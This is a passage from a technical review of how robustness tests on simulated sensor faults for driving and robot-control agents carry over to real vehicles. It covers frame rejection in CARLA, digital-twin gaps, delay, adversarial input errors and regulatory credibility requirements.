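| Surprise, 75% | 241.7 | 105.5 | 71.7 | 100.4 | 275.6 |
| Surprise, 87.5% | 164.1 | −18.1 | 39.2 | 55.1 | 257.5 |
| Classifier, 75% | 571.9 | −188.4 | −466.1 | −578.1 | 483.5 |
| Classifier, 87.5% | 391.2 | −439.1 | −1,237.0 | −717.2 | 228.6 |

The classifier did far better than surprise on the noise it was trained on and mostly better on occlusion, but it failed badly on the other three. A tester who tried only Gaussian noise would have chosen the wrong rule. Surprise had a weaker best result but was much more consistent. The rewards varied widely, with standard deviations of about 100 to 330 for surprise, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

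Zollicoffer and colleagues report that corrupting more of the frames generally did more harm than corrupting each one more severely. A plausible reason is that the agent has to go longer without good data. If the program picks frames independently, the average run of bad frames is 4 when 75% are corrupted and 8 when 87.5% are, regardless of how severe each fault is.

The published numbers support the claim only weakly. Raising the share from 75% to 87.5% lowered the surprise rule's results by an average of 59 points across the five noise types. In a separate experiment with two other ways of cleaning frames, raising the intensity from 0.625 to 0.75 lowered results by 52 and 43 points. These losses are similar, and share and intensity have no common unit, so a step of 0.125 isn't equivalent on the two scales.

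Zollicoffer and colleagues also applied frame rejection to Cosmos, a world model that generates video. On a clip of a robot arm pouring liquid, with 75% of the input corrupted, frame rejection raised a video-quality score from 0.755 to 0.810. No agent acted on the generated video, so the test gives no evidence about control.

### Bird's-eye views that no car has

The CARLA agents had seven inputs: a camera, a LiDAR, a collision sensor and four bird's-eye views. The simulator draws the bird's-eye views from its own record of the scene, and together they show the road layout, other vehicles, traffic signals and the planned route. By default, CarDreamer includes every vehicle within a view's range, even one hidden behind a building. A real car has to estimate this information from its sensors.

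This changes what the failure counts mean. Apart from the collision sensor, six inputs can carry images, and four of them are bird's-eye views. With up to three failures, at least one bird's-eye view is always clean. If the program picks the failed sensors at random, the chance that at least one stays clean is 14 in 15 with four failures and two in three with five. An agent that learns to fall back on these views can do well without using its camera or LiDAR much.

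Gao and colleagues showed that the hidden information can greatly improve an agent's performance. On their hardest right turn, an agent with complete information succeeded in 97.63% of runs. When it could see only the vehicles within the car's field of view, it never succeeded and crashed in 96.11% of runs. Zollicoffer and colleagues may have used an easier version of the turn, but their results could still depend heavily on information that a car would not have.

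The faults are also unrealistic on these views, because glare and colour fringes come from a lens, which a computed map doesn't have. If glare blinded a real car's cameras, the map built from their images would probably look normal but lack a vehicle, rather than turn white. Such a map might cause little surprise and have a low reconstruction error, so both methods could miss the fault. The camera and the map would also fail together, while the study's methods work best when another input stays clean.

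The most useful follow-up would be to repeat the CARLA tests with only cameras, LiDAR and radar. Until then, the results support the narrower claim that an agent can use surprise to find a trustworthy input when there is one. The multi-sensor tests always left at least one sensor clean, so they don't cover failures that affect every sensor at once, such as heavy rain or a power fault. The single-sensor tests come closer to this case, but the agent still depends on good frames arriving between the bad ones.

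### Safety without a separate cost

In Safety Gymnasium, Zollicoffer and colleagues plotted reward and the ratio of reward to cost. They describe their method's ratio as competitive, but not as the best throughout. A ratio can't show whether an agent stayed within a cost limit, so the study has much weaker evidence that the robots remained safe than that they kept earning reward.

The choice of agent adds to the problem, because standard DreamerV3 is not trained to limit cost. Huang and colleagues tested it on the FormulaOne racing task and found an average cost of 56.36, compared with 0.43 for SafeDreamer, which adds a cost limit to the same kind of world model. An agent that has not learned to avoid hazards on clean images has no safe behaviour for noise to disrupt. Running SafeDreamer with and without sensor selection would be a better test of safety.

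The robots' inputs were more realistic than the car's, but still not fully realistic. Two of the three views faced forward from the robot, and the third showed the whole map from above. A ceiling camera could provide that overhead view in a warehouse, but a robot working outdoors usually wouldn't have one.

Zollicoffer and colleagues did not try either method on a physical machine. The repeated inferences would also delay each decision on a car, and the researchers do not report by how much.

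### The later version

The computer-vision conference CVPR 2026 accepted the study for its Findings papers. Zollicoffer and colleagues left the main results essentially unchanged in the Findings version, so the problems with the sensors and the cost ratio remain.

The new supplement adds an experiment on unexpected events, such as a crash or a blocked road, where the car must carry out a prescribed response like pulling over. Zollicoffer and colleagues report that without any response, the failure rate was 100% and the average score was 72. With the response alone, the failure rate was 63.29% and the score was 266. Adding their method lowered the failure rate to 7.69% and raised the score to 390. One failure in 13 runs would give a rate of 7.69%, so the sample may be small, but the improvement is too large to dismiss as chance.

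This partly addresses the concern about real events that look like faults. If something else has already triggered a pull-over, ignoring confusing observations can help the car complete it. But the car still needs a way to detect when it should pull over, and it must not ignore a cyclist in its path while pulling over.

No other team appears to have repeated the study. An extra test that would take little work is to leave every sensor clean, have a pedestrian step in front of the car, and count how often the selection rule drops the inputs that show the pedestrian.

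## Whether results carry over to real sensors and vehicles

Robustness tests in CARLA and Safety Gymnasium add faults to simulated sensor data, which are cleaner and more regular than data from any real sensor. Experiments on physical cars and robots suggest that a fault can do more or less harm in simulation than in reality, and that the agent that performs best in simulation is sometimes not the best in reality.

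### How simulated sensors differ from real ones

A real camera collects light for several milliseconds per frame, and for longer in the dark. At 10 m/s, a car moves 20 cm during a 20-millisecond exposure, so nearby objects smear. The camera also needs several frames to adjust its exposure, so the image can turn almost white as a car leaves a tunnel. Many cameras read out the image row by row, which makes upright poles seem to lean while the car turns. CARLA has settings for exposure, motion blur and lens distortion, but it renders each frame as a single instant, so it doesn't reproduce this lean.

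Real noise also differs because it arises on the camera's sensor, before the camera's software reduces noise, sharpens the image and compresses it. A wrapper adds its noise after those steps. Real noise can therefore look blotchier than noise added independently to each pixel, and an agent may cope with one but not the other.

A simulated camera whose field of view differs from the real camera's could change an agent's score more than many perturbations do. For *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026) built a miniature car and a digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its track. In the twin, widening the camera's field of view from 58 to 120 degrees reduced the car's average route deviation from 35.6 cm to 3.3 cm.

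A real LiDAR's returns depend on what the pulse hits. Black paint returns little light, a puddle reflects the pulse away from the sensor, and glass lets most of it through. CARLA calculates the strength of a return from distance alone and removes points largely at random, so its gaps are scattered, while real gaps often cover one object, such as the side of a dark car. Rain also affects a real LiDAR, but CARLA's weather does not affect its simulated LiDAR. A tester can imitate real gaps by deleting most of the points on a few vehicles.

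Safety Gymnasium's computed "lidar" is even less like a real sensor, because it detects objects even when others block the view. A real laser scanner mounted to scan horizontally above the floor would also miss the flat hazard zones. A physical robot would need a camera and an object detector, which can miss an object, report one that isn't there or mistake one kind for another. Setting the hazard readings to zero for a few steps roughly imitates a missed object, and moving a vase's readings into the hazard positions roughly imitates a misclassified one. Adding Gaussian noise to the readings doesn't imitate any of these errors.

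### Comparing CARLA images with real ones

*DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well BEVFormer, a vehicle detector, works on real images after training in CARLA. Trained on images from the paper's simulated streets, it scored 0.632 on those streets but 0.129 on nuScenes, a set of real driving recordings. When trained on nuScenes instead, it scored 0.591 on nuScenes.

CARLA isn't responsible for the whole drop, because detectors also lose accuracy when they are trained on one set of real recordings and tested on another from a different car and city. Yu and colleagues attribute most of that loss to the cameras, which differ in image processing, compression, resolution and frame rate, but they didn't run an experiment to separate the causes. A detector trained on real recordings from another city would have been the right comparison.

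With a loss this large, it is still unsafe to assume that a network's robustness score in CARLA applies directly on a real road, because real images would be unfamiliar to the network even without glare or mud on the lens.

*DriveE2E* mainly aimed to bring real traffic into CARLA. Roadside cameras recorded more than 100 hours of traffic at 15 intersections in Beijing, and the team rebuilt the intersections and 800 of the scenes, including the traffic lights and weather. The cameras also recorded road users that the test car's own sensors would miss, but these had little effect on this benchmark. Removing all of them changed the driving scores of four agents by less than four points.

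In these scenes, the other road users replay their recorded movements and never react to the test car. In one published example, the agent VAD accelerated too slowly and the vehicle behind drove into it. A perturbation that makes an agent brake for no reason could cause many such crashes, most of which a human driver behind it would avoid. Robustness tests on these scenes should therefore count rear-end collisions separately.

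Another approach is image translation, in which a network makes simulated images look like those of a particular camera. Couto and colleagues trained such a network on 2,559 pairs of simulated and real images taken from matching positions. In their digital twin, a driving network trained on real images strayed from its route by an average of 28.0 cm with raw simulated images and 13.1 cm with translated ones. On the physical track, their compact network averaged 6.1 cm. The figures may come from different networks, but they suggest that driving was harder in the twin than on the track, even with translated images.

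Training on translated images also seemed to help. A larger network completed all four physical routes after training on real and translated images, but only two after training on real images alone.

More recent simulators use generative models to improve the images. *Gen-NCAP*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, describes a simulator that inserts unusual objects into driving scenes according to a text prompt, then uses a video model to remove blur and misplaced edges. The simulator offers 300 scenarios of eight types. More realistic images should help results carry over to real vehicles, but only a comparison with a physical car can show whether agents fail in the same places.

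### Seventy-two perturbations on a Volkswagen Passat

In July 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues reported tests of 41 camera and 31 LiDAR perturbations on a full-size car. The camera tests used a small network, with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, that turned each front-camera image into a steering command. The LiDAR tests used Autoware Mini, a modular system that groups laser points into objects and plans a path around them. The study had three stages:

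1. **Recorded data.** The team altered a 128-second recording of 3,840 images and 640 point clouds. For the camera, they measured how much the steering commands changed. For the LiDAR, they counted how many of the original detections remained.
2. **Vehicle hardware.** They replayed recordings on the Passat's computers to check whether each perturbation ran fast enough for live use. The limit was 33 milliseconds per image and 200 per point cloud, which ruled out five camera and 11 LiDAR perturbations. One detailed snow model took about 36 seconds per point cloud, while the team's simple approximation took 1.6 milliseconds.
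3. **Driving.** The car drove at a fixed 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars and no lane markings while the program altered its live sensor data. Each perturbation started at its highest severity, and the team lowered the severity only after a failure.

On the road, 15 of the 36 remaining camera perturbations and 16 of the 20 LiDAR perturbations caused at least one failure. The other 21 camera perturbations caused none, even at the highest severity. By contrast, every type of perturbation caused failures in the earlier simulator tests reported in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025). Most of the Passat's camera perturbations came from that study's software library, whose highest severity level is harsh: a person can only just make out the scene. The driving networks and roads differed between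 the studies, so the contrast is only a hint that simulation exaggerates the effects of camera faults.

Offline results predicted on-road failures only moderately. For the camera system, steering error on the recording had a rank correlation of 0.56 with on-road failure. For the LiDAR system, lost detections had a correlation of 0.40 with failure. None of the five camera settings with the highest offline error was among the five with the highest on-road failure rate, while two of the five LiDAR settings were.

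The lack of overlap is less serious than it sounds, because the team made 119 drives in this stage, about one per setting, so nearly every failure rate must have been 0 or 100%. Dozens of camera settings would then have tied for worst, and any choice of five would be arbitrary. Snowflakes, which had the highest offline error, did cause failures on the road. With a pass-or-fail outcome, the rank correlation can't exceed about 0.87, even if offline error separates passes from failures perfectly, so a correlation of 0.56 is stronger than it looks.

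Results for individual perturbations are better evidence that offline error can be misleading. The error in this table is the squared change in steering, averaged across all severities.

| Camera perturbation | Offline error | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Failed at severities 2 to 5 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Passed at severity 5 |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | Failed at severities 3 to 5 |
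| Glass blur | 0.23 | Failed at severities 3 to 5 |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | Failed at severity 5 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.10 | Passed at severity 5 |

A tester who used the recording to choose road tests would have tried raindrops before glass blur. The Gaussian noise result also differs sharply from the Dev10 test, where severity 5 ruined the driving of several CARLA agents. The agents and tasks have little in common, but the difference is a reason not to assume that result holds for camera noise in general.

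The LiDAR failures were mostly collisions with parked cars. With random noise added to the LiDAR points, the system kept at least 90% of its detections offline, but the car failed after a tenth of the route. During the drives, nearby vehicles briefly disappeared from the system's list of objects. The average share of vehicles detected within 5 m never fell below 94% in successful runs, so it did not reveal these gaps. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the gaps kept the planner from settling on a path. A tester can record the longest run of missed detections alongside the average.

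### Training on simple faults for real weather

Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained the steering network with one altered copy of each training image, choosing the perturbation and its severity at random. They then drove the original and retrained versions three times each in several real conditions.

| Condition | Original network finished | Retrained network finished |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
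| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the retrained network finished all 12 runs and the original finished one. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference, although 12 successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 22%. The artificial faults did not closely resemble the real ones, so training data may not need to be physically accurate to be useful. Giving a third network the same amount of extra training on clean images would have shown how much of the gain came from the artificial faults.

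Testing seems to need more realism than training. In the street tests, artificial raindrops at full severity did not stop the car, but the original network then failed all three runs with real raindrops. Passing with artificial raindrops was therefore a poor guide to how the car would drive with real ones, although the second test used a longer route and took place on a different day.

The study used only one car on one 450 m street. The camera network had trained on the same street in a different season. It only steered, at a constant speed, and is far smaller than the CARLA agents discussed earlier. The study compares results on recordings with results from driving and has no CARLA version of the street, so its correlations don't measure how well a CARLA result predicts a real one.

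### Small cars and their digital twins

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested the same faults on a 1:16-scale car, driven on an 11 m indoor track, and in its digital twin. They trained three driving networks twice, once on real images and once on simulated ones, and made 642 single-lap runs across the two settings. Most runs used one of 19 image corruptions at one of five severities. The others added an adversarial pattern, computed in advance from the network's training images, that pushed the steering to one side.

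The next table gives the average failure severity in the twin, then on the physical car. A score of 0 means a clean lap, and 15 means the car left the track in the first section and did not recover.

| Network | Corruptions | Adversarial patterns |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 6.0 / 8.2 | 15.0 / 15.0 |
| Chauffeur | 6.9 / 8.9 | 5.1 / 0.0 |
| Epoch | 9.2 / 9.4 | 13.8 / 8.1 |

Image corruptions did more harm on the physical car than in its simulated twin, while adversarial patterns did the same or less. Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images vary more, so a fixed pattern affects them less than it affects a simulator's clean images. For corruptions, the gap depended on the type. With altered brightness, contrast or colour saturation, DAVE-2 completed seven of 15 laps cleanly in the twin but only one of 15 on the real track. With reduced image resolution, it completed ten of 15 cleanly in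 both.

The three networks ranked in the same order in both settings, for corruptions and for adversarial patterns, so testing in the twin would have been enough to identify the most robust one.

The best controller in simulation is not always the best on hardware. Maghsoumi and Fallah call this a "performance flip". Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, produced a clear example with a camera agent and a LiDAR agent that had to drive around obstacles. They ran both agents on a small car, in its digital twin and in two mixed set-ups. In the first, the physical car moved but the agent received simulated sensor data. In the second, the agent received real sensor data with virtual objects drawn into them.

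| Agent and course | Failures on the real car | In the twin | Real car, simulated data | Real car, real data plus virtual objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| LiDAR, obstacles at a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| LiDAR, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

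At the bend, the LiDAR agent was safer in the twin, but the camera agent was safer on the real car. In the unfamiliar room, none of the camera agent's real failures appeared in the twin. Each result comes from three to eight runs, but in several results the runs all succeeded or all failed, and these results point in opposite directions, which would rarely happen by chance.

The sensor data seem to have caused most of the disagreement. When the LiDAR agent's planner received the true obstacle positions, the agent had no failures in the twin or on the real car. The twin's mechanics were also inaccurate. With the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one, and it turned left much more tightly. But these errors had little effect on the agent's path when it had perfect perception.

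Training may explain why the ranking held in one study and reversed in the other. In the 2021 experiment, each network drove in the same setting its training images came from. In the 2025 experiment, the camera agent had trained only on real images, so the twin's images were unfamiliar and even the clean run was in effect a perturbed one. CARLA agents usually train on CARLA images, so their clean runs are a fair baseline. However, their ranking then applies to networks trained in CARLA, and a company would normally retrain its network on real data before putting it in a car.

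Tests that drew virtual objects into real sensor data matched the real outcomes best. A team with a car and a closed track could use this set-up to test dangerous situations safely while adding camera faults to the real images. The team could also run fewer physical tests by choosing them carefully. Stocco and colleagues found that the networks' uncertainty in simulation could help halve the number of tests needed on the real car.

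### Delay on a miniature car

Timing is easier to measure on hardware than to simulate convincingly. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer, 2026) reports the delay between image capture and motor response on a miniature car that sends images over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer. The median delay was 59.5 milliseconds, of which the driving network took only 2.5. About one frame in 20 took 119 milliseconds or more, and the slowest took 308. The system was meant to record ten frames a second but recorded fewer than eight, with gaps of up to 1.04 seconds. A test with a constant delay does not reproduce this variation or these gaps.

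In October 2026, the team reported delaying the images by up to 300 milliseconds in the car's twin, which runs on the robot simulator Webots. The simulated car never left its route. Its average distance from the route was 2.2 cm with no added delay and about 2.4 cm at 27 milliseconds, the typical delay of the real camera link. On the physical track, the same network strayed 3.9 to 6.5 cm, depending on the route.

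So the twin made the driving look roughly twice as accurate as it was. This may be partly because, in the September paper, the team chose the final version of their larger network by how well it drove in the twin. That choice would favour results in the twin if the October tests used the same network.

The car tolerates delay mostly because it drives slowly. At 0.15 m/s, it moves only 4.5 cm in 300 milliseconds. World on Rails, which drives at road speeds in CARLA, failed almost every run with a 200-millisecond delay. Couto and colleagues have not yet repeated the delay test on the physical car. They also delayed only the images, but the largest delays on the real car came from sending commands back to it.

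### Worst-case errors on a physical robot

In the February 2026 study, Fan and colleagues also tried their attack on a small wheeled robot. The attack needs no access to the agent's internals. The agent had learned on the robot itself, with constrained reinforcement learning, to follow an indoor track without driving too fast. Its input was 130 numbers, 128 from a network that compresses the camera image and two for the robot's speed and turning rate. The attack could change each number by up to 0.1 at every step.

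| Errors added | Runs that left the track | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Targeted, using the attacker's own models | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Targeted, using the agent's own network | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

As in simulation, a test with random errors would have missed the danger. When the team doubled the limit on error size to 0.2, targeted errors computed from the agent's own network drove the robot off the track in all nine runs, while random errors of the same size never did.

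The number of times the robot left the track is a clearer result than the cost, which counts each step on which the robot drove or turned too fast, plus every step remaining in the run after it left the track. With the attacker's own models, the typical run ended after 93 of 300 steps, so most of the 65.2% comes from early exits.

Another attack, which used the agent's estimate of future cost, was much weaker on the robot. It caused exits in only three of ten runs because it mainly reduced the throttle. An attack that works well in simulation may therefore need retesting on hardware before anyone treats it as a worst case.

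This result doesn't necessarily contradict the small-car experiment, where physical driving weakened adversarial patterns, because the attacks were different. Stocco and colleagues added one fixed pattern to every image, whereas Fan and colleagues calculated a new error at each step and added it after the camera image had become a list of numbers. An attacker would need to break into the robot's software to do the same, and the team did not try to produce these errors through the lens. Because the agent had trained on the robot, the trial also doesn't test whether an agent trained in a simulator stays safe on hardware.

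### What regulators ask of a simulation

Regulators accept simulated tests of automated vehicles only with evidence that the simulation is credible. The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, list five properties for judging that credibility: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, how much training its users need, and how well it suits the system and conditions under test.

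The manufacturer has to validate the models of the sensors, the vehicle and the surroundings, both separately and together, and estimate the uncertainty in the results. Separate checks matter because one model can mask errors in another. In the 2025 small-car experiment, for example, the twin would have looked reliable if the LiDAR agent's planner had been tested with true obstacle positions, even though the twin missed every failure that the real sensor caused.

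UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, also allows simulation, particularly for situations that are hard to stage on a track or road. The manufacturer must state what the simulation tool covers, show that it is valid for the situation in question, and compare its results with physical tests.

A CARLA driving score under artificial glare would not meet these requirements by itself. The tester would need to measure how the vehicle's own camera responds to glare, check that the simulated camera responds the same way, and repeat some runs on a closed track. The repeated runs should include both faults that the agent handled in simulation and faults that it did not, because errors went in both directions in the small-car experiments.
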